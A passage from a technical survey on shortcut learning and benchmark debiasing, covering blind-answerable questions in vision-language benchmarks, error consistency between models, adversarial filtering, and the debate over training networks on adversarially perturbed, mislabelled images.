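These regularities also raise the scores of ordinary models, which never train on the test questions. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's pipeline to generate 10,000 questions about other scenes and fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video, but also by 18.8 points without it. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) gave a similar model text stating average object and room sizes, computed from VSI-Bench's own answers. The model's score on questions about the distance between objects rose from 0.14 to 0.61.

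### Removing the questions that a blind model can answer

Brown and colleagues propose iterative bias pruning (IBP) to remove exploitable questions. IBP follows AFLite's loop, but its classifiers receive only the text, and it ranks questions by $s(x)$ or $\Delta s(x)$. Pruning stops when no remaining score is above a threshold or a set number of questions has been removed.

They made VSI-Bench-Debiased, the version of VSI-Bench that they released, with handwritten filters instead of this algorithm. They wrote separate filters for each type of question, based on answer statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. The filters removed 2,768 questions, or 54%, and left 2,362. The table gives the scores of LLaVA-Video-7B before and after fine-tuning on the 10,000 generated questions.

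| Model | Original, with video | Original, blind | Gap | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

The fine-tuned model's blind score fell by 12.7 points and its score with video by 8.4, so the gap between them widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, as expected if the filters mainly removed questions that the model could answer without the video. But many shortcuts remain. Fine-tuning still raised the blind score on the debiased questions by 11.7 points, two-thirds of the gain with video. The filters may also have added a shortcut, since removing objects of average size makes the average less often the right answer. Brown and colleagues did not run the stress-test again on the remaining questions.

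To check that the choice of questions mattered, they compared each method with removing the same number at random. These are the gaps for the fine-tuned model:

| Method | Questions removed | Gap | Gap after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 | – |
| IBP, multiple-choice and numerical questions ranked separately | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| IBP, same share of every question type | 54% | 14.1 | 12.2 |
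| IBP, same number of each type as the hand-written filters | 54% | 14.5 and 14.7 (two runs) | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 | 12.4 |

IBP works on VSI-Bench only when it runs within each question type, and even then it works less well than filters written by people who had studied the questions. On MMMU, removing the 100 questions with the highest $\Delta s(x)$ changed another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range for random removals (4.6 to 8.8). This result is expected for a benchmark with few learnable shortcuts, but it is a weak control because the same model's gap also hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased. The gap changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points for five of the seven models tested there. It widened most for the two models with the highest blind scores, the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B and Cambrian-S (from 19.2 to 26.0).

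Pruning also changes the mix of questions. The hand-written filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction, 69% of the hard ones and only 2% of the easy ones, which raised the share of easy questions in that task from 22% to 55%. This change in mix alone can change a model's score, and Brown and colleagues advise against replacing the original set with the debiased one. The mix does not explain the whole effect on the gap, because IBP widened the gap to 14.1 while removing the same share of every question type.

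The set of removed questions depends on the reference classifier too. Of the 200 questions that the language-model version of the test removed from VSI-Bench, only 68 were among the 1,000 that the random forest removed, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The two versions ranked questions by different scores, which may explain part of the disagreement. But changing only the language model, from Qwen2-7B to LLaMA-3-8B, replaced about 40% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions.

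Later papers sometimes read too much into scores on the debiased set. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that a new model's score fell only from 62.7 to 56.4 and takes this as evidence of real spatial understanding. But a drop of 6.3 points is weak evidence of what a model relies on. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, five models without fine-tuning on VSI-Bench-style questions lost between 2 and 7 points, and the fine-tuned model, which had learned many shortcuts, lost 8.4. *SIMS-V* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from gains of 7.7 and 5.4 points on the debiased set after training on simulated scenes. Some of those gains could also appear in blind tests, where the model doesn't see the video, as most of LLaVA-Video-7B's did. Both papers would need blind scores to support their conclusions.

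*ReVSI* (2026) took the more laborious approach of rebuilding VSI-Bench instead of pruning it. The researchers re-annotated the objects, corrected wrong answers and balanced the answer distributions, for example by adding questions about single objects so that "2" was no longer the answer to most counting questions. Models fine-tuned on spatial data outperformed their base models by much less on the new benchmark than on VSI-Bench. The researchers also removed every frame that showed the object in question, so that the correct count was zero, and replaced whole videos with black frames for questions about size. Several models still scored surprisingly high in these tests. Such tests show directly that a particular model is answering without visual evidence, which a stress-test of the questions does not.

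### Filters built on blind answers

MMStar and MMMU-Pro both select questions by checking whether existing language models can answer them without the images, without training those models on the benchmark. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) describes how MMStar began with 22,401 questions from six benchmarks. Eight language models tried to answer them from the text alone, and the filter kept the 11,607 that at most two models got right. Reviewers then chose 1,500 that they judged to need the image.

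Without the images, language models score close to the chance rate of 24.6% on MMStar. This is partly circular for the eight models used in the filter, because the filter removed most of the questions they could answer. The scores of models outside the filter, such as Vicuna-13B's 23.3%, are better evidence.

The same paper proposes two measures for a model trained on images and text. Multimodal gain is the model's score with images minus its score without them. Multimodal leakage is the amount by which its score without images exceeds that of the language model it was built from. Leakage could mean that the multimodal model saw test questions during training. On MMMU, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% with images and 43.6% without, and its underlying language model scored 25.7%. The gain is only 1.2 points and the leakage is 17.9. However, the language model reached 35.1% when the prompt included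 two worked examples, so much of the apparent leakage may come from learning how to answer such questions.

In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave four language models ten attempts at each MMMU question without its image. They removed a question if at least three models each got it right more than five times. They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions and increased the answer options from four to ten, with GPT-4o writing the new options and people checking them. Reviewers then dropped 70 questions whose images were irrelevant. With images, GPT-4o scored 64.7% on the final 1,730 questions when they had four options and 54.0% when they had ten. Some of that drop is due to the lower chance of guessing correctly.

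Newer models can answer many of the questions that such filters kept. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro each correctly answered between 45% and 50% of a four-option version of MMMU-Pro without images, far above the 25% expected from guessing. Removing every question that at least one of them got right left 428 of the 1,730. This overstates how many questions can be answered without images, because if three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions.

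The wording of a blind test also affects the score. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions without their images, and it did better when they asked as if the image were attached than when they said it was missing and asked for a guess. A filter that asks models to guess can therefore miss questions that they would answer correctly without the image if prompted normally.

Filtering based on existing models' answers can also leave patterns that a model could learn, which is why Brown and colleagues trained on the test set. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the answer options without the questions. It scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset other researchers had selected to reduce this kind of shortcut. The filter had appeared to work because models prompted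 without training do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag.

The small model also scored 51% on MMMU-Pro without the question or the image. This may be an overestimate, because Chandak and colleagues combined the benchmark's text and screenshot versions, which contain the same questions, so a random split could put one copy in the training half and the other in the test half. MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, does not have this problem. It was made from MMLU by having a language model write extra wrong answers, which raised the number of options from four to ten. The score from the options alone was 41%, compared with 39% on MMLU, even though the chance of guessing correctly had fallen from 25% to 10%. The extra wrong answers probably made the correct answer easier to recognise by its style.

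A model can answer correctly from partial input without relying on a shallow pattern. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of language models that received only the answer options. Some of the models inferred the probable question and then answered it. An item that can be answered this way does not test whether a model uses the question, but a model that does so may still have the knowledge the benchmark was meant to measure.

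## Whether one model's mistakes test another model

Every method so far uses one model's mistakes to test or train another. This can diagnose shortcut learning only if the target model relies on the same shortcut as the reference classifier. A target model can do well on the mistake set while relying on a different shortcut, or do badly without relying on any shortcut because the items are hard or mislabelled. Researchers can partly check whether two models share a shortcut by measuring how much their mistakes overlap.

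### Overlap beyond chance

Accurate models agree on most items whatever features they use. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two observers who are each right 95% of the time and answer independently. On 90.5% of items, they are either both right or both wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be the accuracies of two models, and $c_{\text{obs}}$ the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. Then

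$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The error consistency, $\kappa$, is 1 if two models fail on exactly the same items, 0 if their errors are independent, and negative if they share fewer errors than expected by chance.

Suppose two classifiers each label 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and 60 images defeat both:

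| | Second classifier right | Second classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier right | 860 | 40 |
| First classifier wrong | 40 | 60 |

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.92 and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$, so $\kappa = 0.10/0.18 \approx 0.56$. The second classifier correctly classifies 40 of the 100 examples that the first one gets wrong. If their errors were independent, it would correctly classify about 90 of them.

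If two models have the same accuracy $p$, the accuracy of one on the other's mistake set is $p(1-\kappa)$. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when accuracies are equal, $\kappa$ is the probability that one model copies the other's result, if it answers independently the rest of the time. Every copied result on the mistake set is wrong, so the model can be right there only when it answers independently, which it does with probability $1-\kappa$.

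When two models differ in accuracy, $\kappa$ can be misleadingly low. If one model is right 95% of the time and another 70%, $\kappa$ cannot exceed 0.22, even if the weaker model also misses every example the better one misses. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models of similar accuracy.

High error consistency doesn't show why the models fail together. On Colored MNIST, two classifiers that use only colour have an error consistency of 1. So do two classifiers that use only the digit, because both fail on the flipped labels. A classifier that uses only colour and one that uses only the digit have an error consistency of 0. Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shared strategy.

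### Image models

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen networks trained on ImageNet with human observers, using line drawings, silhouettes and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three experiments, the networks agreed with one another more than people did. The highest error consistency, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in depth and in how their layers connect. If their accuracies were equal, each would correctly classify only about a fifth as many of the images the other got wrong as it would if their errors were independent. Pezeshki and colleagues recommended giving the reference classifier the same architecture as the target, but this result suggests that architecture matters less than they feared when networks are trained on the same data.

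Human mistakes would test these networks much less well. On the images with conflicting shape and texture, error consistency averaged 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. Consistency with people has been higher for newer vision models, though *LAION-C* (2025) still reports values of only 0.15 to 0.45.

Small differences in these values mean little. Klein and colleagues calculate that with 400 images and a true error consistency of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide. When they added intervals to published comparisons, the gap between people and machines remained, but many differences between vision models were not significant.

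### Language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two language models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

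Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Tieman and Markou (2026) correct for the appeal of some wrong options in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they use the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question match. Their measure is the share of cases where both models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases where at least one is wrong. After the correction, the excess over chance averaged about 0.14 across ten benchmarks, on a scale up to 1. The models share errors beyond what tempting options explain, but the raw agreement rates overstate how much.

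For a mistake set, it matters more whether models fail on the same items than whether they give the same wrong answer. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) measured this overlap in text classification by dividing the number of documents both models got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. In one task the average was 52%, compared with about 13% if the errors were unrelated.

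*FinGREAT* (2026) includes two recent models with equal accuracy, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. On 483 passages from financial documents, the two models made errors on 43, and both were wrong on 27 of those. Each therefore made 35 errors, and by chance they would share only two or three. Their error consistency is about 0.75. Each model is right on 8 of the 35 passages the other gets wrong (23%), compared with 93% of all passages. With only 35 passages, the confidence interval for the 23% is roughly 12% to 39%, but even the upper end is far below 93%. *FinGREAT* notes that such overlap does not show whether the cause is training data, model behaviour or ambiguous passages.

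Choosing a reference model from another company gives little independence. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the errors of 15 models on a mix of benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families. On a harder benchmark, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. The same seems to hold for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

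Comparing models in pairs can also miss items that every model gets wrong. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Some of these problems may be unusually hard, and others may have a wrong answer key, so failing them is weak evidence of a shortcut.

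### Filtering with eighteen different models

Phang and colleagues also tested how much the choice of reference model affects a benchmark filtered with AFLite. They used each of their 18 pretrained models in turn to filter SNLI, MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, then scored all 18 on every filtered set. They used separate copies of each model for filtering and scoring. Both copies started from the same pretrained network, but they trained the filtering copy on only part of the training data.

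Stronger filters generally left harder questions, though most models stayed well above chance on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA even with the strongest filter. On three of the datasets, however, the weakest models scored slightly higher as the filter became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models follow simple rules, so a weak filter keeps the questions that break those rules. A stronger filter answers some of these questions correctly and removes them. If so, a weak model's mistakes, unlike a strong model's, test whether other weak models follow the same simple rules.

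The order of the models also changed with the filter. On MultiNLI, the strongest filter left most scores within a range of about ten points, so a few questions could move a model several places. This effect alone would move models up as often as down. But almost every model fell in the ranking when the filter came from its own pretrained network, most by several places, and none rose. The few that did not fall were among the weakest and had little or no room to fall.

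### Why the filtering model loses most

The filtering model's extra loss follows from selecting items by that model's errors, so it does not mean that the model relies on shortcuts more than the others do. Suppose models A and B each get 800 of 1,000 items right. Both fail on the same 100 items because those items are hard. Each model also fails on another 100 of the remaining 900 for reasons specific to it, such as a gap in its training data, and about 11 of these failures coincide by chance.

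A's mistake set contains its 200 errors, so A scores 0% on it. B gets 89 of them right, or about 45%. On B's mistake set the scores are reversed, even though the two models are equally good and neither has a shortcut. Now suppose a second copy of A, fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained network, repeats 60 of A's 100 individual errors. It gets 40 items right, or 20%, which is well below B's score only because of its relation to A.

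B's score also drops, from 80% to 45%, because half of A's mistake set consists of items that are hard for both models. Someone who saw only the drop might conclude that B shares a shortcut with A.

### Questions written or kept because models failed

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) relies on people to find a model's mistakes. Crowd workers wrote sentence pairs like those in MultiNLI and saw immediately whether the model misclassified them. The developers collected the pairs in three rounds, using BERT-Large in the first and RoBERTa-Large in the other two. Before each round, they trained the model on SNLI, MultiNLI and the ANLI pairs collected so far.

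Phang and colleagues trained their models on SNLI and MultiNLI only, then tested them on ANLI. In the first round, about half of the models scored at chance, which is about a third, and the stronger ones did significantly better. In the second and third rounds, most were at chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance in both of these rounds, which shows that the writers had found pairs that lead it towards particular wrong answers. Phang and colleagues tested a different copy of RoBERTa-Large from the one the writers had worked against, so these weaknesses persisted after retraining. For other models, the same pairs were hard but not systematically misleading.

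A filtered benchmark takes its items from an existing pool, whereas ANLI's writers could keep changing a sentence until the model failed. The resulting pairs can expose a weakness that is rare in ordinary data, but a model's score on them is a poor measure of how often that weakness would matter in ordinary data.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) combines writing and filtering, and uses several models as the filter. Each question is tested on leading language models before submission and rejected if they answer it correctly. Graduate-level reviewers check the remaining questions, and organisers and experts approve the final set. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, the models failed to answer about 13,000 questions correctly, and 2,500 made it into the exam.

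When the benchmark launched in January 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best score, 8.3%. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%. In summer 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first, with 55.5%. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

The rule makes the early scores hard to interpret. Any model used in the filter had to score close to zero, however capable it was, because the developers had removed the questions it could answer. Newer models were not used in the filter, so they can correctly answer questions that earlier models missed for reasons specific to those models. Some of the rise since 2025 would therefore have appeared even if the newer models were no better, but a 47-point increase is far too large for this effect to explain most of it. The filter also favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that gives the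 true answer is marked wrong. The reviews are meant to catch these questions.

This doesn't make the exam a test of shortcut learning, because the developers selected questions for difficulty without checking why the models failed. A question about an obscure fact can pass the filter as easily as one on which a shortcut fails.

### Two classifiers from one language model

Even classifiers built from the same network can follow different features. Experiments from 2026 on the language model Qwen3-1.7B show this with texts in which two features always occur together. For example, every passage in one class is code with Spanish text, and every passage in the other is English prose. A classifier can separate these classes by language or by the presence of code. Testing it on Spanish prose and English code then shows which feature it uses.

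The experiments covered 37 features, from capital letters to lying, which gave 663 usable pairs. Each pair could be combined in two ways (for example, Spanish with code or Spanish with prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. The researchers compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the model's weights, with probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the unchanged model's activations.

Each feature turned out to have a fairly stable strength $s$. If $\Delta_{AB}$ is the average log-odds by which a classifier favours feature $A$ over feature $B$ on the held-out combinations, then

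$$\Delta_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

This works like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. When a pair was left out of the fitting, the fitted strengths still predicted that pair's winner 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

The strengths depend on how the classifier learns. The rank correlation between the strengths for fine-tuning and those for probes, which average activations over the passage, was only 0.63. Probes rely more on features that change the average activation a lot, while fine-tuned models are more sensitive to local marks, such as a random string planted once in the passage. The rankings were more alike across language models, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. A probe on a different model was therefore a better guide to which features a probe would rely on than a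 fine-tuned version of the same model.

Suppose 90% of the code passages in a training set for detecting code are in Spanish and, independently, 90% contain a planted string. Most prose passages have neither feature. A probe that relies on language fails on English code, but a fine-tuned model that relies on the string still classifies about 90% of those passages correctly, because they contain the string. Testing the fine-tuned model on the probe's mistakes therefore doesn't reveal that it also relies on a shortcut.

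Even models trained by the same method can follow different features. When two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the fine-tuned model followed, and about 40% of such runs produced a model that gave almost every passage the same label. These experiments are an extreme case because the two features always indicated the same label in training. A person designed the experiments, and an AI system mostly carried them out. The researcher who wrote them up thought the overall picture was about 80% likely to be right.

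### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs several reference models that don't share the target's pretrained network, because a model that shares it would introduce the selection effect. Phang and colleagues recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to measure a dataset's difficulty. The reference models should also have learned the task in a similar way to the target, because otherwise they may rely on different features.

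Whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to whether they are unrelated. Tieman and Markou compared models by how well their answers to the same open-ended prompts compress together, since shared patterns make the compressed text shorter. They then removed the similarity that remained after scrambling the order of the characters. Correlated failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs by this measure and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. They have not yet tested whether picking dissimilar models improves a system, but the measure requires only the models' outputs.

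Reporting the target's score on each reference's mistakes separately is better than pooling the models by majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the 90.5% of the best single model, because the models tended to fail together. Keeping only the items that every reference gets wrong is not a solution either, because few would remain and those are the most likely to have wrong labels or ambiguous wording. In the same paper, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Someone should check the labels of items that every reference gets wrong before using them.

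The test also needs a control set with the same labels and similar difficulty, in which the suspected shortcut points to the right answer. Items that the reference model got right are not a good control by themselves, since they tend to be easier for every model. One way to match difficulty is to use agreement among human annotators. Another is to run a comparison model known not to use the shortcut, for instance because its training data were balanced.

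Suppose the target scores 85% on the control set and 45% on the mistake set, while the comparison model scores 85% and 70%. The mistake set is then 15 points harder for a model without the shortcut, so only the other 25 points of the target's 40-point drop are evidence of shortcut learning. If the comparison model also fell to 45%, the target's low score would not be evidence of a shortcut.

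## Training on wrong labels: adversarial examples and natural errors

The methods described so far keep the true label of every example that the reference classifier gets wrong. Some researchers have instead kept the classifier's wrong labels and trained a new network only on these mislabeled examples. The new network still classifies ordinary images far better than chance. This effect was first found with adversarial examples, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

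### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model changes its prediction. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a network that recognises a photograph of a panda but gives a different answer for a copy that a person can't tell from the original.

The usual way to make one is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a wrong class $t$, calculates how the network's loss for that class depends on each pixel, and moves the pixels a little in the direction that lowers it. After each step, the attacker brings the image back within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ of the original $x$. Many such steps approximately solve

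$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon} L_f(x', t)$$

where $L_f(x', t)$ is the loss of network $f$ when the label is $t$. The result often fools other networks trained separately on the same task, a property called transfer.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to features of the data that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. For labels $y = \pm 1$ and features scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, they call a feature $g$ useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

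$$\mathbb{E}[y\, g(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\, g(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.3 with the label, and an attacker can shift its value by 0.5. Its worst-case correlation is −0.2, so it is useful but non-robust. A feature with a correlation of 0.9 that an attacker can shift by only 0.1 is robust.

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary test images as well as training images, and fails only when someone tampers with the image. It therefore counts as a shortcut only if the model is also meant to work on tampered images.

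### Two datasets of mislabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 photographs, then perturbed each training image towards a target class, using 100 steps of PGD with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and labelled the result with that class. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change of this size, spread evenly, moves each number by about 0.009, or about two of 255 brightness levels. They then trained a new network on the perturbed images alone and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels.

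They built two datasets this way. In the first, they chose the target class at random, so what a person sees in an image is unrelated to its label. In the second, the target was always the next class in the list, so every image labelled "cat" shows a bird. A network that learned from the visible content of the second dataset would call ordinary birds cats and score about 0%.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
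|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal, but 118 of those classes are dogs, so accuracy there probably depends mostly on the dog images.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested the network trained with fixed targets against shifted test labels, where the right answer for a bird was "cat". It scored 16.2%, compared with 43.7% on the true labels. It had therefore learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content, even though both matched the training labels.

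The result depends on which network the attack targets. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with an adversarially trained source network, meaning one trained on correctly labeled images that are perturbed anew at every step. Such a network relies much less on non-robust features. With fixed targets, a new network trained on the resulting images scored only 5.8% on true labels and 65.5% on shifted labels, so it had mostly learned the visible content.

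### Ordinary mistakes also work

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the adversarial perturbations are not necessary. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then replaced the labels of the 50,000 training images with the model's predictions and deleted every image it had classified correctly. This left 18,768 unaltered images, all with labels that differed from the originals. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test set.

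Wallace trained the new network on the images the first network had misclassified, using its predicted labels instead of the true ones. These wrong labels are not random. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) suggest how a network could learn from them. A moderately accurate network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that image can learn the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs.

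In his second experiment, Wallace trained a network on the handwritten digits of MNIST to 99.1% accuracy and had it label the clothing pictures of FashionMNIST, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels classified 91.04% of the MNIST test digits correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when Wallace adjusted the clothing pictures to have the same average brightness and contrast as the digits. The new network was not trained on any digits, so its ability to classify them must have come from the first network's labels.

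### Distillation or features of the data?

Wallace concludes that all these experiments are a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. If so, the results of Ilyas and colleagues can be explained without special features in the perturbations. He illustrates this with 32 random points in a plane, each with a random label. A small network memorised all 32 labels. Wallace moved the points slightly so that the network misclassified them, then trained a second network on the moved points and the wrong labels. The second network gave the original label for 23 of the 32 original points. Random guessing would do that well about 1% of the time. Since the labels were random, the second network could only have recovered the first one's decision boundary.

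Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network cannot be copying the first one's weights, because the experiment also works when the two have different architectures. They conclude that it must be learning the same features, as they had proposed. If those features were useless on ordinary images, the new network would classify those images poorly. They also argue that a few data points can determine a very simple classifier but not a deep network, and cite a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise.

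Both sides agree that the wrong labels carry information from the first network. Wallace's experiment with points in the plane shows that a second network can recover the first one's answers even when the data contain nothing useful to learn. However, he tested the second network on the points that the first had memorised. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, neither network had trained on the test images, so the second must have learned something that also holds for new images.

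### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

If distillation were the whole explanation, any set of examples that fools the first network should teach a new one to imitate it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed a set that does not. His attack lowers the target network's loss for the wrong class $t$, as PGD does, but also lowers the loss of ten other networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ for the true class $y$:

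$$L_f(x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L_{f_i}(x', y)$$

The perturbation therefore has to fool $f$ without fooling the others. Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10 with this attack and with ordinary PGD. He ran each attack with a limit on the change to each pixel value ($L_\infty$) and, separately, with a limit on the overall size of the change ($L_2$). In the table, "transfer" is how often the attack also makes a separately trained network predict the target class. The last two columns give the accuracy of a network trained on the perturbed images.

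| Attack | Success on $f$ | Transfer | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, $L_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $L_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, $L_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fool $f$ almost as often as PGD's, but a network trained on them learns only the visible content. He concludes that some adversarial examples exploit useful features and others only quirks of one network, depending on how the attacker finds them.

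Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also use the result against Wallace. The labels in Nakkiran's dataset agree with the first network's predictions, as the labels in their own dataset do, yet a new network trained on Nakkiran's dataset does not recover the first one. The dataset also fits a trend that Ilyas and colleagues had already found across five architectures, where the attacks transferred most often to the architectures that learned best from the perturbed images.

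The lack of useful features may not be the only reason for the 2.5%. The second term of Nakkiran's loss also strengthens whatever the other ten networks use to recognise the true class, so the examples may contain extra evidence for that class. A network trained on them would learn to associate this evidence with the shifted label.

Engstrom and colleagues point out that their fixed-target network learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content. Nakkiran's $L_\infty$ run with PGD gave the opposite result, 40.4% for the visible content and 23.7% for the perturbations, so which one a network learns more from depends on the details of the attack.

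Nakkiran also describes a task with no non-robust features. Each image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained to 99.9% accuracy on 10,000 such images can be made to switch its prediction on almost every test image with a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network is robust if training stops after one epoch, so its fragility comes from memorising the wrong labels.

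### Leakage of robust features

Goh (2019) raised a different objection in *Robust Feature Leakage*: small perturbations might also contain weak traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. With random targets, the feature starts out uncorrelated with the new label. After the attack, a cat labelled "cat" has the value 1.1 and a cat labelled "dog" has 0.9, and the values for dogs shift the same way. The average correlation with the label is now 0.1, which may be enough for a new network to learn the feature.

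Goh measured this leakage by training a linear classifier on ten features that he could prove were robust. When he trained it on the random-target images, it scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. The right comparison is the 63.3% accuracy for CIFAR-10. Goh instead uses 88%, the figure for Restricted ImageNet, and so understates the leakage's share of the result. The 23.5% is also a lower bound on the leakage, since a more complex classifier might extract more.

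On the fixed-target images, the same classifier scored 6.81%, which is below chance, as expected from the cat and dog example. When all cats are labeled "dog" and all dogs "cat", the attack only weakens the feature's correlation with the label from −1 to −0.9, so a classifier that relies on the feature still learns to predict the wrong class. Goh therefore considers the fixed-target result more reliable evidence for non-robust features, and Engstrom and colleagues say they designed that dataset partly to rule out leakage.

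### Later tests

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with another architecture and reached 77.1% accuracy with random targets and 42.8% with fixed ones. They drew the random targets only from the nine wrong classes. Ilyas and colleagues had drawn from all ten, so about a tenth of their images kept the right label. The new result shows that these correct labels were not needed. Perturbing only a few pixels also worked, reaching 54.9% with random targets.

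Kumano and colleagues also explain the effect mathematically for a simple case. They consider a network with one hidden layer, two classes, and training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ that are nearly at right angles to one another when treated as vectors. Such a network classifies an image $z$ by the sign of

$$F(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle$$

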